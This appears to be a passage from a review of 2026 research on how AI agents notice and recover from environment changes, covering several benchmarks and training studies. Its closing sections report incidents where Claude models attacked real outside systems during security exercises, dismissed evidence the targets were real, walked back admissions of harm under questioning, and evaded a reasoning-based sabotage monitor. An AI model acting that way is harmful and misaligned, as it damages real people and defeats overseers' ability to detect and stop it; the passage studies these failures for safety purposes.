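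Newer models still had trouble choosing what to test. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of decisions in areas such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the agent picks one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines the best action based on a few of the case's attributes. Between batches of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each action would do.

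Partway through, a new attribute replaces one in the rule, and a third attribute's effect reverses. In the rover example, this would be like slips depending on load instead of speed, while wet ground began to improve grip. The agent isn't told about these changes. It sees its scores but, by default, loses access to the past cases. Like an alarm that goes off when the rover is late, a falling score therefore signals that something changed, but not which part of the rule changed.

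| Model | Accuracy | Test cases tried | Old test cases repeated after the change | Score for naming what changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
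| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3% |

Accuracy is scaled so that random choices score 0% and perfect ones score 100%, with partial credit for near misses. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model.

The weakest models tried very few test cases, but making agents try more didn't help. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number, the average number of cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8 and accuracy fell by 2 points. This result probably doesn't cover the two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, because the starting average matches the table only if we leave them out. Letting agents keep their past cases raised accuracy by 9.4 points on average.

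Wang and colleagues infer that the agents can reason from good evidence but choose uninformative test cases. A test case is informative only if the competing explanations predict different results for it. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how informative the cases were, so their inference is a plausible guess.

### Noticing and naming the change

Six of the eight models had learned the rule before the change, scoring clearly above chance. All six then lost accuracy, by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches they had partly recovered but were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

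Wang and colleagues scored diagnosis by asking each agent to describe the rule before and after the change, then comparing the differences between the two descriptions with the true changes. The agent gave the same description both times in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall, and in 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna. In these episodes, the agent had either not noticed the change or not connected its lower scores with the rule.

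The score for naming what changed is harder to interpret, because an agent that misunderstood the original rule will also get the difference wrong. This may partly explain GPT-6 Luna's low score of 10.0%, since the model was only moderately good at identifying which attributes mattered in the first place.

Most of the models gave diagnoses that were more often incomplete than wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash named a change, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 58% of the changes. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 78% and 39%. An operator could use such a diagnosis as a lead, but shouldn't assume that every mechanism it omits is unchanged.

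Reversals were harder to find than replacements. In 17.7% of episodes, the agent identified the replaced attribute and its replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% it found the reversal but missed the replacement. A reversal does not change which attributes matter, so an agent that checks only for that will miss it. To detect a reversal, the agent must also get the direction right both before and after the change.

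Repeating old test cases is a direct way to find such changes. Within each of the better models, episodes with more repeats tended to have better diagnoses. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more cases than Gemini 3.8 Flash and diagnosed the change less well, so agents also differ in how they interpret the results.

All these changes happen inside a single rule, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can describe how one mechanism has changed, not whether it can tell if the weather, the tyres or the road is responsible.

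### Diagnosing the cause and revising the plan

In practical computer work, agents often run into a change without looking for it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, created such situations with an automated pipeline called AGNI. It takes a command-line task that GPT-5.5 has solved and identifies an assumption behind the solution, such as having permission to write to a folder. It then makes that assumption false without changing the instructions or the grading. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails and GPT-5.5 can still find a new one.

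Singh and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3. They tested no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model. The average success rate fell on all three sets of tasks:

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
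| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

A model's success rate on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well it handled the changed versions. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the changed versions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4% of the original tasks and 74.2% of the changed versions.

When the instructions described the change but not how to handle it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance on Endless Terminals (range 59% to 82%). So most of the loss came from having to discover the change during the task, and the rest came from the difficulty of working around a known change.

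Disclosure removes the need both to notice a change and to diagnose it, so it can't show which of the two was the problem. For that, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read through the runs and mark how far each one got. Adding the success rates gives a fairly complete picture for two of the models:

| Runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
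| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed changes equally often. Grok-4.20 fell behind mainly at diagnosis, and more of its runs then failed at each later stage. Weaker models were also more likely to retry an approach that had already failed. The comparison may be biased toward GPT-5.5, because it graded its own runs and the pipeline had selected tasks it could solve. But the gap is even wider in the success rates, which come from automatic checks of the result.

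More reasoning between actions often helped. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, found similar failures in everyday tasks such as buying the cheapest flight while prices change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the 227 tasks, at 35.4%. Comparing successful and failed runs, Hui and colleagues identified three recurring mistakes:

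- The agent went on acting as if nothing had changed, for example by retrying a blocked route.
- It noticed a failure but misread the cause, for example by treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault.
- It changed its plan but never checked whether the new plan met the goal.

The last mistake is easy to overlook when discussing diagnosis. A rover that correctly identifies its tyres as the problem and switches to dry roads still needs to check whether its deliveries now arrive on time.

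### Recovering by search

Agents can also recover from a change without working out its structure. In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), agents must solve five computer tasks in a row using 28 tools with meaningless names. Between tasks, seven of the names move to different tools.

Because the names move in a cycle, the agent can follow them to the tool it needs. If the old name for reading files now lists folders, the agent can try the old name for listing folders next, and so on. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent knew all the old names, compared with about 14 on average for a blind search.

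Claude Sonnet 5 did best of the 15 models when names moved, completing all its episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 90%, but the average was 23%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 35%, so these scores can go out of date quickly.

Even the best models recovered mostly by trying one name after another. Soon after finding a moved tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the next name in the chain 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected from picking at random. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, slightly more than chance. With more reasoning, both models completed more episodes but didn't follow the chain much more often.

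Toh and colleagues calculate that Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many extra actions as the chain would require, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.6 times as many. These figures overstate the effect of the change because Toh and colleagues assume that an agent could otherwise solve each task in five actions, and neither model was that efficient even when no names moved. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 21 more actions per task when names moved than when they didn't, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 19 more, which is still between four and five times the expected 4.25. Neither model had tried all 28 tools before the first move, so the method that needs fewer actions wasn't always available.

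A written memory of what each name does helped four models complete more episodes, but it can preserve outdated information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with a memory than without one. Agents can also discard too much. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected that names had moved and cleared its whole list of tools. Three quarters of the names had not moved since the previous task, so most of what it discarded was probably still correct, although Toh and colleagues present this as good memory management.

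Search works less well when failures have several possible causes. Toh and colleagues also combined moved names with random timeouts and strict step limits, so an error could mean either that a tool had moved or just that the agent should try again. Claude Sonnet 5 completed none of its episodes under these conditions, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 25%.

### What training improved

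Ordinary training on computer tasks didn't teach agents to handle changes. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 unmodified tasks. They then tried training on 4,000 of those tasks plus a changed version of each. The table shows success rates on Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training data.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
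| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 original tasks and their changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with a label for the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

In the last row, the model had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This improved its results even though the reward still depended only on solving the task. Adding rewards for particular patterns of labels made little further difference, and one lowered success on changed tasks to 25.1%, so an agent can apparently learn to produce more "diagnose" steps without diagnosing better.

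The same pipeline produced the changed tasks for training and testing, so the gains may not extend far beyond the kinds of changes used in training. On TB-Lite, which comes from a different source, training on changed tasks raised the success rate only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Hui and colleagues edited successful runs before training a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The edits removed blind retries and added steps to diagnose a failure, refresh the agent's information and verify the final result. The untrained model scored 10.6% on STT-Arena. Training on the original runs raised this to 23.1%, and training on the edited runs raised it to 25.1%, with less than half as many tool calls. Most of the gain therefore came from training on changing environments, while the edits mainly reduced tool calls. Further reinforcement learning brought the score to 27.2%.

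### When evidence does not change conduct

In benchmarks, a better diagnosis usually leads to a better score. But in several incidents in 2026, models had strong evidence about which environment they were in, and it barely affected what they did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The exercises ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products.

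The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, and the original model's reasoning didn't address that question after 27% of its actions. But after the other 72%, it described the evidence as part of a simulation. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so in the middle of a long task that it had begun by assuming it was in a simulation.

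Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time, though it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of those replays.

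Questioning the model had a similarly weak effect. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, the question led it to lower its estimate of the probability that its target was real from 5% to 1–2% or less.

Neither figure would justify continuing. An agent doesn't need to be sure of its diagnosis before stopping, just as the rover's operator doesn't need to be sure the tyres are worn before paying for an inspection. If harming a real organisation is a hundred times as bad as failing an exercise, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the organisation is real is above about 1%.

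The other two cases that Anthropic examined in depth involved different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its error, although in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but it was mistaken about what it was allowed to do because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

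Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When a message restating the task's limits came immediately before Claude Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. That rate fell to 40% when the model had taken three steps since the message. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen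 in ordinary use.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) later replayed the scenario in simulation and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The problem was particularly prominent in Claude Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

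AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement did stop the original plan. The scenarios differed, and Anthropic placed its statement right before the decision, where its reminders also worked best. Timing could explain part of the difference in results, but neither investigation tested this directly. Both show that a model can answer "is this real?" correctly without acting on the answer.

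A model's mistaken diagnosis can also mislead the people or systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would not have flagged Claude Mythos 5, because it judged from the model's written reasoning that no real system was at risk. An operator therefore needs some evidence about the environment that doesn't come through the agent, such as a record of which outside systems the agent has contacted.

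A model that can tell one environment from another can also tell a test from deployment, which makes test results harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the systems had been real, or they might have mistaken them for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did. The test can't distinguish these possibilities. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
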